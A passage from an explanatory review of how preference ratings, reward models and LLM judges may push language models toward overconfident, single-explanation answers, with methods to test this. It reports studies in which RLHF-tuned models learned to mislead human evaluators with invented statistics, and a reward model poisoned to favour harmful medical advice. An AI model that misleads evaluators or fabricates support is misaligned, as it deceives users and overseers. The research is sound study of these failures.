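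However, the experiment corrected for length, not for the bias against hedging. It shows that a fix for wordiness can make a model overconfident. A fix for overconfidence could plausibly make answers wordy or evasive, but the experiment didn't test this. It also used only one small language model. When the researchers re-tested Fein's method as a correction for length, by having reward models pick the best of many drafts, it still improved results for four of the five. Substitution is therefore a reason to check for side effects when correcting the bias against hedging, rather than to leave it uncorrected.

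Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real fix from a substitution, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on the answers the language model writes after tuning, which aren't in the fixed set. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published remedies, and none of the published reports gave enough information to rule out substitution. *BiasReducer* (2026), a newer correction whose targets include a preference for assertive language, describes three benchmarks made of fixed answer pairs, so good results on those wouldn't rule out substitution either.

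### Disagreement among raters

Even a reward model with no bias against hedges would give each answer a single score, which leaves little room for disagreement about what makes an answer good. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting ties and slight preferences.

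Most of these disagreements weren't mistakes. Length was the most common source, and others included layout and prompts with more than one reasonable reading. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters who disagree about such a pair may want different amounts of detail.

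Developers usually keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-two vote is recorded the same way as a five-to-zero vote. This strengthens small preferences a little. If five raters each have a 53% chance of choosing the plain answer over the hedged one, the majority chooses it 56% of the time.

Keeping every vote has limited benefit. When a reward model gives each answer one number, it can only represent an even split as a tie, so a pair that sharply divides raters looks the same as a pair they find equally good. In practice, the scores for pairs that divided raters often weren't close to tied. Zhang and colleagues trained one type of reward model to predict ratings on a five-point scale, using the combined judgement of several raters. The average gap between the model's scores for two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the winner, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86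 when most called a tie. Using the size of the gap to identify pairs that divided raters worked slightly worse than guessing, including for Bradley-Terry models trained on every vote.

The alternative reward model predicts an average score and a spread for each answer. Suppose two answers have the same average. Raters call a difference of less than 0.5 a tie and a difference of 1.5 or more a strong preference. If the difference between raters' scores for the two answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will strongly prefer either answer. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference. Models of this kind predicted raters' choices as well as ordinary reward models did. They were also better than chance at identifying pairs that raters disagreed on, though far from reliable.

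A developer could use the spread to avoid training on some raters' preference for confidence as if all raters shared it. But the spread doesn't measure how much doubt a claim deserves. Raters may disagree about the necklace answers even though no fact is in dispute, and they may all prefer the same confident but false answer. *RewardUQ* (2026) addresses a different uncertainty, which comes from the reward model's limited training data, by adding upper and lower bounds to each score. Wide bounds on hedged answers would show a developer that the penalty for hedging is based on little data.

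### Language models as judges

Developers also prompt general-purpose language models to grade answers or pick the better of two. These judges cost less than human raters and produce both training data and test results, so a bias against hedged answers can affect both what models learn and which ones score well on tests.

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, gave five judges pairs in which one answer followed an instruction correctly and the other didn't. They then added common hedges or strengtheners without changing the rest of the content. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer:

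| Judge | Both plain | Correct answer hedged | Wrong answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | 77% | 47% | 94% |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 77% | 58% | 90% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 89% | 72% | 96% |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 93% | 86% | 95% |
| **GPT-4o** | 93% | 88% | 96% |

Plain statements scored highest, followed by answers with strengtheners, then hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in human preference data and in a reward model's scores.

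Stronger judges were less affected in these pairs, but not in every task. In a separate task, the judges only had to mark a response right or wrong against a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 93% of one set of correct answers when they were plain and 74% when they were hedged, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged ones. Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", were close to refusals.

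Nine people who did a smaller version of the marking task were right 87% of the time, whether or not the answers contained hedges, so a judge's penalty for hedging in this task doesn't match human behaviour. Like the judge, they had the reference answer, so the result doesn't show that raters ignore hedges when they must decide for themselves what is correct.

The penalty for hedging can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 59% of comparisons, but in only 23% after Lee and colleagues hedged the stronger model's answers. Its Bradley-Terry score fell by about 1.6, at least ten times the gap implied by hedged texts' win rates in the human preference datasets. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different kinds of answers, but a developer who replaced human raters with this judge would penalize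 hedging far more heavily.

These judges are all old now, but later work finds similar patterns. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models grade job-interview answers with identical technical content. Llama 70B's evaluations described none of the hedged answers as showing clear understanding, but described five of the confident ones as showing exceptional or deep competence. The numbers are small, and an employer might have reasons to value confidence in an interview that don't apply to a factual answer.

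*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and judges, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about values, such as the importance of family. Without information about the user, the models tended to favour confident, wordy answers. Even with a description of the user, they leaned toward the user's preferred style over the user's values when the two conflicted. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) examined 12 biases, including assertiveness, and found that even strong systems, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Skywork-Llama reward model, were highly susceptible to several of them.

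Judges also tend to name a winner where people disagree. In one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, a judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided raters and 73% of those on which they agreed. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) proposes that a judge should instead predict how a group of experts would divide, and separates disagreement among the experts from the judge's uncertainty about their views. In a test using dice with known biases, the judge's stated confidence did not predict its error, so asking a judge how sure it is won't solve the problem.

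There is much less evidence on how judges treat answers that give several explanations. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a judge gave answers to ambiguous prompts an average of 8.5 out of 10 when they covered several interpretations and 6.9 when they asked what the user meant. That counts against a general dislike of multiple possibilities, although the comparison was with clarifying questions, not single confident answers.

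A judge's instructions can also penalize answers that name several possibilities. Under the grading prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge must mark "X or Y" as incorrect unless every candidate is right. This makes sense for the questions it covers, which have one factual answer. A person following the same rule agreed with the judge 98% of the time. If a developer reused the rule for the shopkeeper's question, "the roadworks or the price rise" would be marked incorrect whenever the answer key named only one of them, even if no one could tell from the records which it was.

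## Whether training on preferences makes models overconfident

Reward models penalize hedges more consistently than raters do, but this affects users only if tuning changes what the language model writes. Models often become less calibrated after tuning. It is hard to tell how much preference ratings contribute, because benchmark grading, imitation of confident text and reinforcement learning on checkable answers could all have a similar effect.

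### From a slight preference to a strong habit

The ideal tuned model, which perfectly balances a high score against the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, gives answer y with probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the answer's probability before tuning, and r(y) is its score. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to"; a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily training penalizes drift from the original model. The smaller β is, the more the model concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization aims for the same ideal model.

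The rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, exp(r_A − r_B) equals the odds that raters choose A over B, so

tuned odds of A over B = original odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, tuning raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. Suppose answer A attributes a shop's poor sales to roadworks alone, answer B gives three causes, and the model is equally likely to produce either before tuning. If 60% of raters prefer A, their odds are 1.5 to 1. Tuning raises the odds to about 58 to 1, so the tuned model produces A about 98% of the time.

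The same thing happens to the small penalty in HUMAINE, where a typical lead in calibration multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 0.91. If both answers start out equally likely, the odds after tuning are 0.91 to the tenth power, or about 0.39. That is about 2.6 to 1 against the better calibrated answer, which the model now gives 28% of the time. The effect depends heavily on β:

| β | Story A, which 60% of raters prefer | Better calibrated answer, which 48% of raters prefer |
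|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | 48% |
| **0.5** | 69% | 45% |
| **0.1** | 98% | 28% |
| **0.05** | over 99.9% | 13% |

The result also depends on how often the original model produced story A. If it did so only 5% of the time, tuning at β = 0.1 would raise that to 75%.

Tuning also amplifies the qualities that raters are right to like. In HUMAINE, a typical lead in substance multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.28, and tuning at β = 0.1 raises that factor to about 12. An answer that led in both substance and calibration would therefore be about 4.6 times as likely as its rival, despite the penalty for calibration.

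These calculations assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, that training reaches the ideal balance, and that no other reward is involved. In practice, reward models often penalize hedges more than raters do, which would make the effect larger. Developers usually stop training before it reaches that balance, and they add other rewards that can weaken or reverse the effect. The value of β also means little unless the scale of the scores is known, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. HUMAINE's odds ratio comes from whole conversations with different models, not from two versions of one answer. The examples therefore don't predict how any particular model will behave.

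The 2025 survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that raters often prefer confident answers, and that a reward favouring confidence over accuracy would shift a model toward detailed fabrications. The formula supports the claim about reward, but the ratings only weakly support the claim about raters.

### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known comparison is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The charts measure GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions by the probability it gave to each letter, A to D. Before reinforcement learning, those probabilities closely matched how often the letters were correct, but afterwards the match was much worse.

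GPT-4 is no longer a current model, and the charts don't measure its tone. A model can assign 99% probability to the letter B and still write "I think it's B". OpenAI also reported that the training after pretraining made GPT-4's answers more factually accurate, even though its calibration got worse.

Preference tuning can make a model overconfident even if no rater likes confident prose. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the first answer is right 70% of the time on such questions. If raters prefer the first answer 60% of the time because it looks more likely to be correct, tuning at β = 0.1 raises its probability to over 99%. That answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the model is now badly overconfident.

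Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar pattern in many newer models. They asked each model the same question repeatedly, grouped answers with the same meaning, and treated the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If seven of ten answers mean "Paris", the model is 70% confident. Models that had only learned to predict text were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but models with further tuning were not. In one line of models, the version tuned with direct preference optimization was badly miscalibrated, more so than the original or the version trained on example answers.

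Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation for the good calibration of untuned models. If a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining tends to close the gap. Training with a reward based on ratings lacks this correction, because it favours high-scoring answers whether or not the model's probabilities match its accuracy.

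Untuned models also lost calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering, so preference training isn't the only thing that harms it. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that good calibration requires a model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

This miscalibration is partly reversible. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average gap of 19.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for a model tuned with direct preference optimization. Temperature scaling, which softens all of a model's probabilities by a common factor, reduced the gap only to 11.3 points, which suggests that preference tuning did more than sharpen every probability equally. Further training aimed at calibration reduced the gap to 2.4 points.

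Evidence on wording is thinner, since Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models with and without RLHF could not isolate the effect of the ratings.

### Learning to convince people

A model could also become better at persuading people without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

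The researchers ran the question task with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI models. Reinforcement learning barely improved correctness in any of the three settings, but people approved the outputs more often. They also accepted many more of the wrong ones:

| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
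|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions, task-specific reward** | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Questions, general reward** | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programming** | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Tuning changed the model's arguments more than its tone, so a model can become more misleading while still hedging. In one example, both the original and tuned models began with "I think Answer B is right", but the tuned model supported this wrong answer with invented statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Elsewhere, the tuned model argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

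The programming result is weak evidence about preference ratings because software assigned the reward. It rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. The tuned model often wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, and its programs were harder to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question task. The training software cut the passages so short that the language model lacked the information needed to answer in about 86 to 88% of the examples. The reward model's input left out the passage entirely, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

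In their rerun with the general reward, Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, gave both models the full passages and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup the score had risen without any gain in accuracy. When they restored the missing-information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then, the score no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the original result also seems to have depended on the model or other details of the setup.

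Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Wen defends the design by arguing that people who judge AI answers often lack information too. That is true of many raters, but developers would normally try to give the model enough information to answer. The original experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor its judge can find the truth, but weak evidence about ordinary preference training, where a correct answer often earns a higher score.

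### Rewarding agreement and certainty directly

Another way to study the effect is to build the suspected bias into the reward. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and took one away for contradicting it. Words that expressed certainty could add up to half a point. Hedging earned 0.2 points, so the reward was highest for agreeing and lowest for correcting the error. The penalty for drift used β = 0.1, as in the examples above.

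Sahoo then tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.7 points before training and 10.3 after. A difference this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time if the training had no effect, so the experiment did not demonstrate the "collapse" in the paper's title. A comparison model trained on correct trivia answers had a gap of 9.9 points.

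The small change doesn't prove that such a reward is harmless either. Training was short, and the model had already corrected the planted error in two of three sampled responses before training began. Sahoo describes the starting model as pretrained weights but credits instruction tuning for its resistance. If the model had already been instruction-tuned, that tuning may have done some damage to its calibration before the experiment started. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D, but the reward for certainty applied to wording, which could have changed a great deal without affecting those probabilities.

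Even a large effect would have shown only what happens when a developer rewards agreement and certainty, not that raters reward them. The raters in the preference datasets slightly disfavoured strengtheners, which is the opposite of the bonus Sahoo used.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues give a different explanation, in which confident errors begin before anyone rates an answer. They asked an AI model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

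Their argument starts with facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If it has learned to predict text well, it will still consider many dates plausible and sometimes write one of them. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using the model to sort statements into true and false, treating a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that

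error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid answers / possible wrong answers) − δ

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of real text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. A model that can't sort true birthdays from false ones must therefore make errors, even if its training text contained none. In a simplified case, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

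A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer match those of real text. Too much caution, like too much confidence, can therefore make a model poorly calibrated in this technical sense.

The second half of the argument is about why further training doesn't eliminate the guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if the model is 95% sure that its guess is wrong.

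Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined are graded this way. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with some false statements. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a developer who reduces a model's guessing may see its scores fall and abandon the improvement.

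The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests this on 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models from late 2025 answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, from 49% to 42%. When the scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, abstaining raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models also scored lower on accuracy but higher with the penalty.

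This is strong evidence that common tests favour guessing, but it doesn't show how much those tests have shaped any released model. The argument is also more about whether a model answers than about how confident it sounds. A grader who gives full credit to "I think it was 1912" doesn't teach the model to drop "I think". Tests that penalize a model for not answering could teach it to guess, and raters who dislike doubt could teach it to state its guesses without hedging.

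Kalai and colleagues also note that RLHF and direct preference optimization have reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Preference training can evidently make a model more truthful in some areas, even if it worsens calibration in others.

### Imitation and checkable rewards

A model might also learn overconfidence from example answers. The people who write them usually know the facts or look them up, so they can reasonably answer without hedging. A model that imitates their tone may also use it for questions it can't answer.

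Naboulsi (2026) provides some evidence for this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* The study followed three lines of open models through successive stages of training and checked whether the sources they cited existed and supported what the models wrote. Fabrication rose steeply when the models learned from example answers, then levelled off during preference tuning and the final stage. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated chance that a response contained at least one bad citation rose from 4.8% in the original models to 56.7% in the fully tuned ones.

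Part of this rise comes from the models learning to cite sources. Only 5% of responses from one original model contained a citation, compared with 76% from its final version. Preference tuning contributed, raising the share of responses with citations by about 17 to 21 percentage points in all three model lines. When the prompt asked for sources, fabrication rose from 34% to 74% in tuned models but fell in the original ones. Naboulsi points out that this increase could come from models following the request rather than from a reward for looking well sourced.

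Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a third possible cause. If software gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, training rewards guessing, as a test does. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of many questions that look alike to it. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. At β = 0.1, the formula for the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. This is much larger than the factor of 2.6 from HUMAINE's penalty on calibration, although points from a checker and scores from a reward model aren't on the same scale.

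Training with a checker that scores only the final answer would also have a different kind of effect from training on preferences. Tone doesn't affect the score, so the training doesn't push a model to drop its hedges. It can make guessing common while leaving the model's wording as earlier training shaped it.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts that overconfidence should appear at a different point and respond to a different change:

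| Possible cause | When overconfidence should grow | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference ratings** | During tuning on preferences | Removing the penalty on hedges from the reward |
| **Imitation** | During training on example answers | Adding examples that admit doubt where the model lacks knowledge |
| **Checkable rewards** | During reinforcement learning with a checker | Giving "I don't know" some credit |
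| **Benchmark grading** | As developers choose between versions | Choosing by a score that penalizes errors |

Comparisons between training stages have had mixed results. Naboulsi found that fabricated citations rose most steeply during imitation training, while Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration was worst after preference tuning. These results are compatible, because a model can learn to produce impressive details at one stage and become overconfident in its answers at another.

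Comparing training stages can't show whether the reward causes overconfidence, since each stage also changes the prompts and the data. A better experiment would tune two copies of one model on the same prompts, with reward models that differ only in whether they penalize hedging. If the copy without the penalty hedged more where it was likely to be wrong, the penalty would be a cause of overconfidence. Leng and colleagues came close to this test when they retrained a reward model. Calibration error then fell, which is good evidence that the reward affects the confidence a model states, but not that raters caused the original bias.

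### The claim that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth

DeVilling (2025) makes a much stronger claim in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that confident fabrication is a structural result of RLHF. DeVilling reasons that raters reward answers that seem helpful and polished, and that nothing in the training pushes a model toward accuracy ("truth carries no gradient"). The argument is philosophical and includes no new experiments.

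The evidence contradicts the claim about truth. Raters reward substance more strongly than they penalize doubt, and Chandna and colleagues' model became much more accurate once it and its reward model were given the passages. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was more factual after tuning. A more defensible claim is that preference training pushes models toward truth less strongly when neither the raters nor the reward model can check an answer.

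RLHF also can't be the only source of confident fabrication. DeVilling describes a chatbot that gives an exact time in Tokyo, then replies when challenged that it has no access to a clock. A model trained only to predict text could make the same mistake, because a time is the natural way to continue "It is currently". Kalai and colleagues' proof applies to such models, and Naboulsi's results suggest that imitation can make fabrication much more common before preference tuning begins.

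DeVilling's argument is stronger where it separates a model's internal probabilities from its wording. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "The answer is" every time, readers can't tell that each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. Restoring the calibration of a model's probabilities would not fix its wording. For the same reason, the GPT-4 charts and Sahoo's experiment are poor tests of DeVilling's thesis, which is mainly about the wording of models' answers.

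A model could judge the probabilities of several explanations well and still give only one in its answer. DeVilling imagines a model that gives a 40% probability to invasion by the Sea Peoples as the cause of the Bronze Age collapse, 30% to climate change, 20% to a wider breakdown of economic and political systems, and 10% to other theories. This model could still tell a student that the Sea Peoples caused the collapse.

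Suppose the model gives one of these stories per answer, in proportion to their probabilities, and 60% of raters prefer the Sea Peoples story to each alternative. At β = 0.1, tuning would raise that story's share from 40% to about 97%, so students who would have heard different explanations before tuning would nearly all hear the same one. But if the model could also write an answer that combined the causes, and raters preferred it, as readers did in the experiment with explanations from Reddit, tuning would make that answer dominant instead. The before-and-after studies described here did not count how many causes models gave, so they can't show which outcome occurs in practice.

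## How to test ratings and models for the bias

Existing studies mostly test one or two of the links between raters and a finished model, and they use different models and questions. To trace overconfidence back to raters, researchers would need to test every link for a single model, starting with the ratings its developer used.

### Ratings

In ordinary preference data, hedged answers often differ from plain ones in length, accuracy and much else. Logistic regression can separate these differences by estimating how much each feature changes an answer's odds of winning when the other features stay the same:

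log odds that A beats B = b_H(H_A − H_B) + b_L(L_A − L_B) + b_C(C_A − C_B) + b_R(R_A − R_B) + (m_A − m_B)

H is 1 for an answer that hedges and 0 for one that doesn't. L is length, C is 1 for a correct answer, R is 1 for a refusal, and m is the general strength of the model that wrote the answer. The regression finds the values that best fit the raters' choices. If b_H, the coefficient on H, is −0.12, raters choose a hedged answer over an otherwise equal unhedged one about 47% of the time.

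Leaving out a feature can make raters appear to penalize hedging when they don't. Suppose that in each of 1,000 comparisons a rater sees one hedged answer and one plain one. In 200 of them the hedged answer also refuses the request, and it wins only 40. In the other 800 it wins 400. Hedged answers win 44% overall, which makes it look as if raters dislike hedging, but they only dislike refusals. Without the m terms, a weak model that hedges a lot would similarly make hedging look bad.

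An answer key or an expert should determine correctness, since Hosking's raters overlooked most of the errors in assertive answers. Adding a term for the interaction between hedging and correctness (H × C) then shows whether a hedge lowers the rating of a right answer more than that of a wrong one, as it should. If hedges lower both ratings equally, raters either dislike all doubt or can't tell which answers are wrong.

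A regression can only adjust for features that someone has recorded. Movva and colleagues' automated search can find some that a researcher would miss, but adding a hedge to one copy of an answer and leaving the other alone is more reliable. Raters who see both copies side by side may guess the purpose of the test, so different raters could compare each copy with the same third answer. A researcher needs about 2,200 side-by-side comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 47%, or about 8,700 comparisons with a third answer.

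### Reward models

Reward models are easier to test, because a researcher can score thousands of minimal pairs, which are answers that differ in only one feature. Fein and colleagues used a stock hedge to check whether correctness always affected the score more than hedging did. A fuller test would vary the hedge's wording and position and include a neutral phrase of the same length, such as "On the question of last month's sales". If the neutral phrase lowers the score as much as the hedge does, the reward model is penalizing extra words or a delayed answer rather than doubt.

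Reward models use different scales, so the raw score drop from a hedge can't be compared directly across models. Researchers can make it comparable by dividing it by the average score gap between right and wrong answers. If right answers score 3 points higher than wrong ones on average and a hedge lowers the score by 1.2 points, hedging lowers the score 40% as much as being wrong does. Above 100%, a hedged right answer would typically score lower than an unhedged wrong one.

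Minimal pairs that vary the number of causes are harder to write, because a second cause adds words. Extra detail about the first cause can make the one-cause answer just as long. "The roadworks closed the street for two weeks and caused the fall" and "The roadworks on the street and the higher prices caused the fall" are both twelve words long and equally confident. Adding "probably" to both would show whether the preference for one cause depends on a confident tone.

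### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure a tuned model's calibration, a researcher needs a number for its confidence in each answer, either a percentage that the model states or a probability it assigns internally. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

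Here n_k is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

For both measures lower is better. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right:

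| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 42 × 0.1² + 18 × 0.9² = 15.0 |
| **60%** | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6² = 9.6 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, and the Brier score is (15.0 + 9.6)/100 = 0.246. That is a poor score, since a model that always gave 50% confidence would get 0.25. One that always gave 66%, the overall accuracy, would get 0.224 and have no calibration error, but readers couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to trust.

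Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If the model had given the first 60 answers at 50% confidence, the error would still be 0.12, but the model would be underconfident. Subtracting overall accuracy from average confidence shows the direction, which here is 78% − 66%, or 12 points of overconfidence. Small samples also add error. On 100 answers like these, a perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration error of about 0.04 by luck alone.

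Some benchmarks already collect the confidence scores needed to test for this bias. The official prompt for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, includes a request for a confidence score with each answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses that prompt but scores only the answers, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Before and after preference training

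To see what preference training changes, a developer can ask the same questions of two saved copies of the model, one from just before that training and one from just after. The earlier copy should already have learned from example answers, because a model without that training may not answer questions at all.

A model that has become more accurate has less reason to hedge, so a fall in hedging isn't necessarily a fault. Comparing the answers to questions that both checkpoints got wrong is more informative. Suppose 30 of those answers lost a hedge and 10 gained one. If losing and gaining a hedge were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand tries.

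Training can also make hedges rarer without making them less informative. Suppose a model hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and training halves both rates. A hedge is still twice as common on wrong answers, so it is as good a warning as before, but the share of wrong answers without a hedge rises from 60% to 80%.

Counting particular words misses some of what makes an answer sound sure. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at a better measure in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. Coders scored 800 texts for assertiveness, and the researchers trained GPT-4o to predict those scores. The trained model's average squared error was less than half that of earlier tools, and its scores correlated fairly well (0.55 to 0.59) with ratings from 467 Americans.

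Ghafouri and colleagues then compared the assertiveness of GPT-4's explanations with the scores GPT-4 gave for its certainty that political statements were true or false. The correlation was only 0.3, and it was close to zero for the explanations in the survey. That was partly because GPT-4o had rewritten many of the survey explanations to sound more or less assertive, while their certainty scores stayed the same. The 0.3 is therefore the fairer estimate. The researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't detect a model that sounds too sure about everything by the same amount.

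### Changing the labels

Comparing checkpoints shows when overconfidence appears. To find out whether the ratings cause it, a researcher has to change the ratings, retrain, and measure again. The researcher could have raters judge the same pairs again with the correct answers in front of them, or could rebalance the existing labels. If plain answers won 530 of 1,000 comparisons with hedged ones, dropping 60 of those wins at random leaves 470 on each side. The researcher should balance separately among pairs that are alike in correctness and refusals. Otherwise the new data would teach the reward model to favour hedged answers that lost for good reasons.

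In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) used a similar design to study harmful advice. They used 1,000 pairs of medical answers, one harmful and one sound, matched for length and hedging, to train a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful answer was labelled as the winner in each pair. After training, the model scored the harmful answer higher in 88% of 799 new pairs, up from 0% before. A different language model had written the new pairs, so the reward model couldn't rely on one writer's style. Its score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8% to 78.5%, so a developer who checked only that score could have missed the change.

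Puri and Prakash also trained a control copy on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair marked as preferred. The copy still scored the sound answer higher in about 90% of the new pairs, but the sound answer's average lead shrank from 37 points to 3. So retraining on a harmless preference can greatly change a reward model's scores.

A hedging experiment should therefore compare at least three reward models, trained on the original labels, on labels rebalanced for hedging, and on labels rebalanced for something unrelated, such as politeness. The researcher would then tune a copy of the same language model against each reward model. If the scores shrink by a factor of 12, as they did in the control, the penalty for drifting from the original model becomes 12 times as strong relative to the scores. The tuned model might then hedge more just because training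 had changed it less. Rescaling each reward model's scores to the same spread would prevent this.

The original ratings would be a likely cause of the bias if the copy tuned on labels rebalanced for hedging hedged more than the other two copies, and if the increase was larger on wrong answers than on right ones. A null result would suggest that the cause was an earlier stage of training or another reward, provided the rebalancing had removed the reward model's penalty for hedging.

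Developers who use direct preference optimization would need to run the experiment with that method, because the same labels can have a strong effect on a reward model and a weak one on a language model. When Puri and Prakash used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on the same medical pairs, the share of new pairs in which the model gave the harmful answer the higher probability rose from 25% to 67%. For Qwen3 8B, it rose only from 23% to 30%.

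### A coding sheet for explanations

These designs can also test for single-explanation answers once researchers decide what to count. In the proposed coding sheet below, which is untested, a coder records four things about each answer.

The coder first counts the causes the answer names. A chain of events that starts from one cause counts once, and a cause the answer mentions only to dismiss doesn't count. The coder then records whether the answer weights the causes, either by ranking them ("mostly the roadworks") or by giving numbers ("about two thirds"). Finally, the coder notes whether the answer states a rival explanation, meaning one that would make its main claim wrong, and whether it names any evidence that would change the conclusion.

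Here is the sheet for the four earlier answers about the shop's sales, plus a new one:

| Answer | Causes named | Weights given | Rival explanation stated | Evidence that would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The roadworks caused the fall." | 1 | None | No | No |
| "I think the roadworks may have caused the fall." | 1 | None | No | No |
| "The roadworks, the price rise and the new rival caused the fall, and the roadworks did most of it." | 3 | Ranking | No | No |
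| "The roadworks probably did most of it, but the price rise and the new rival may have contributed." | 3 | Ranking | No | No |
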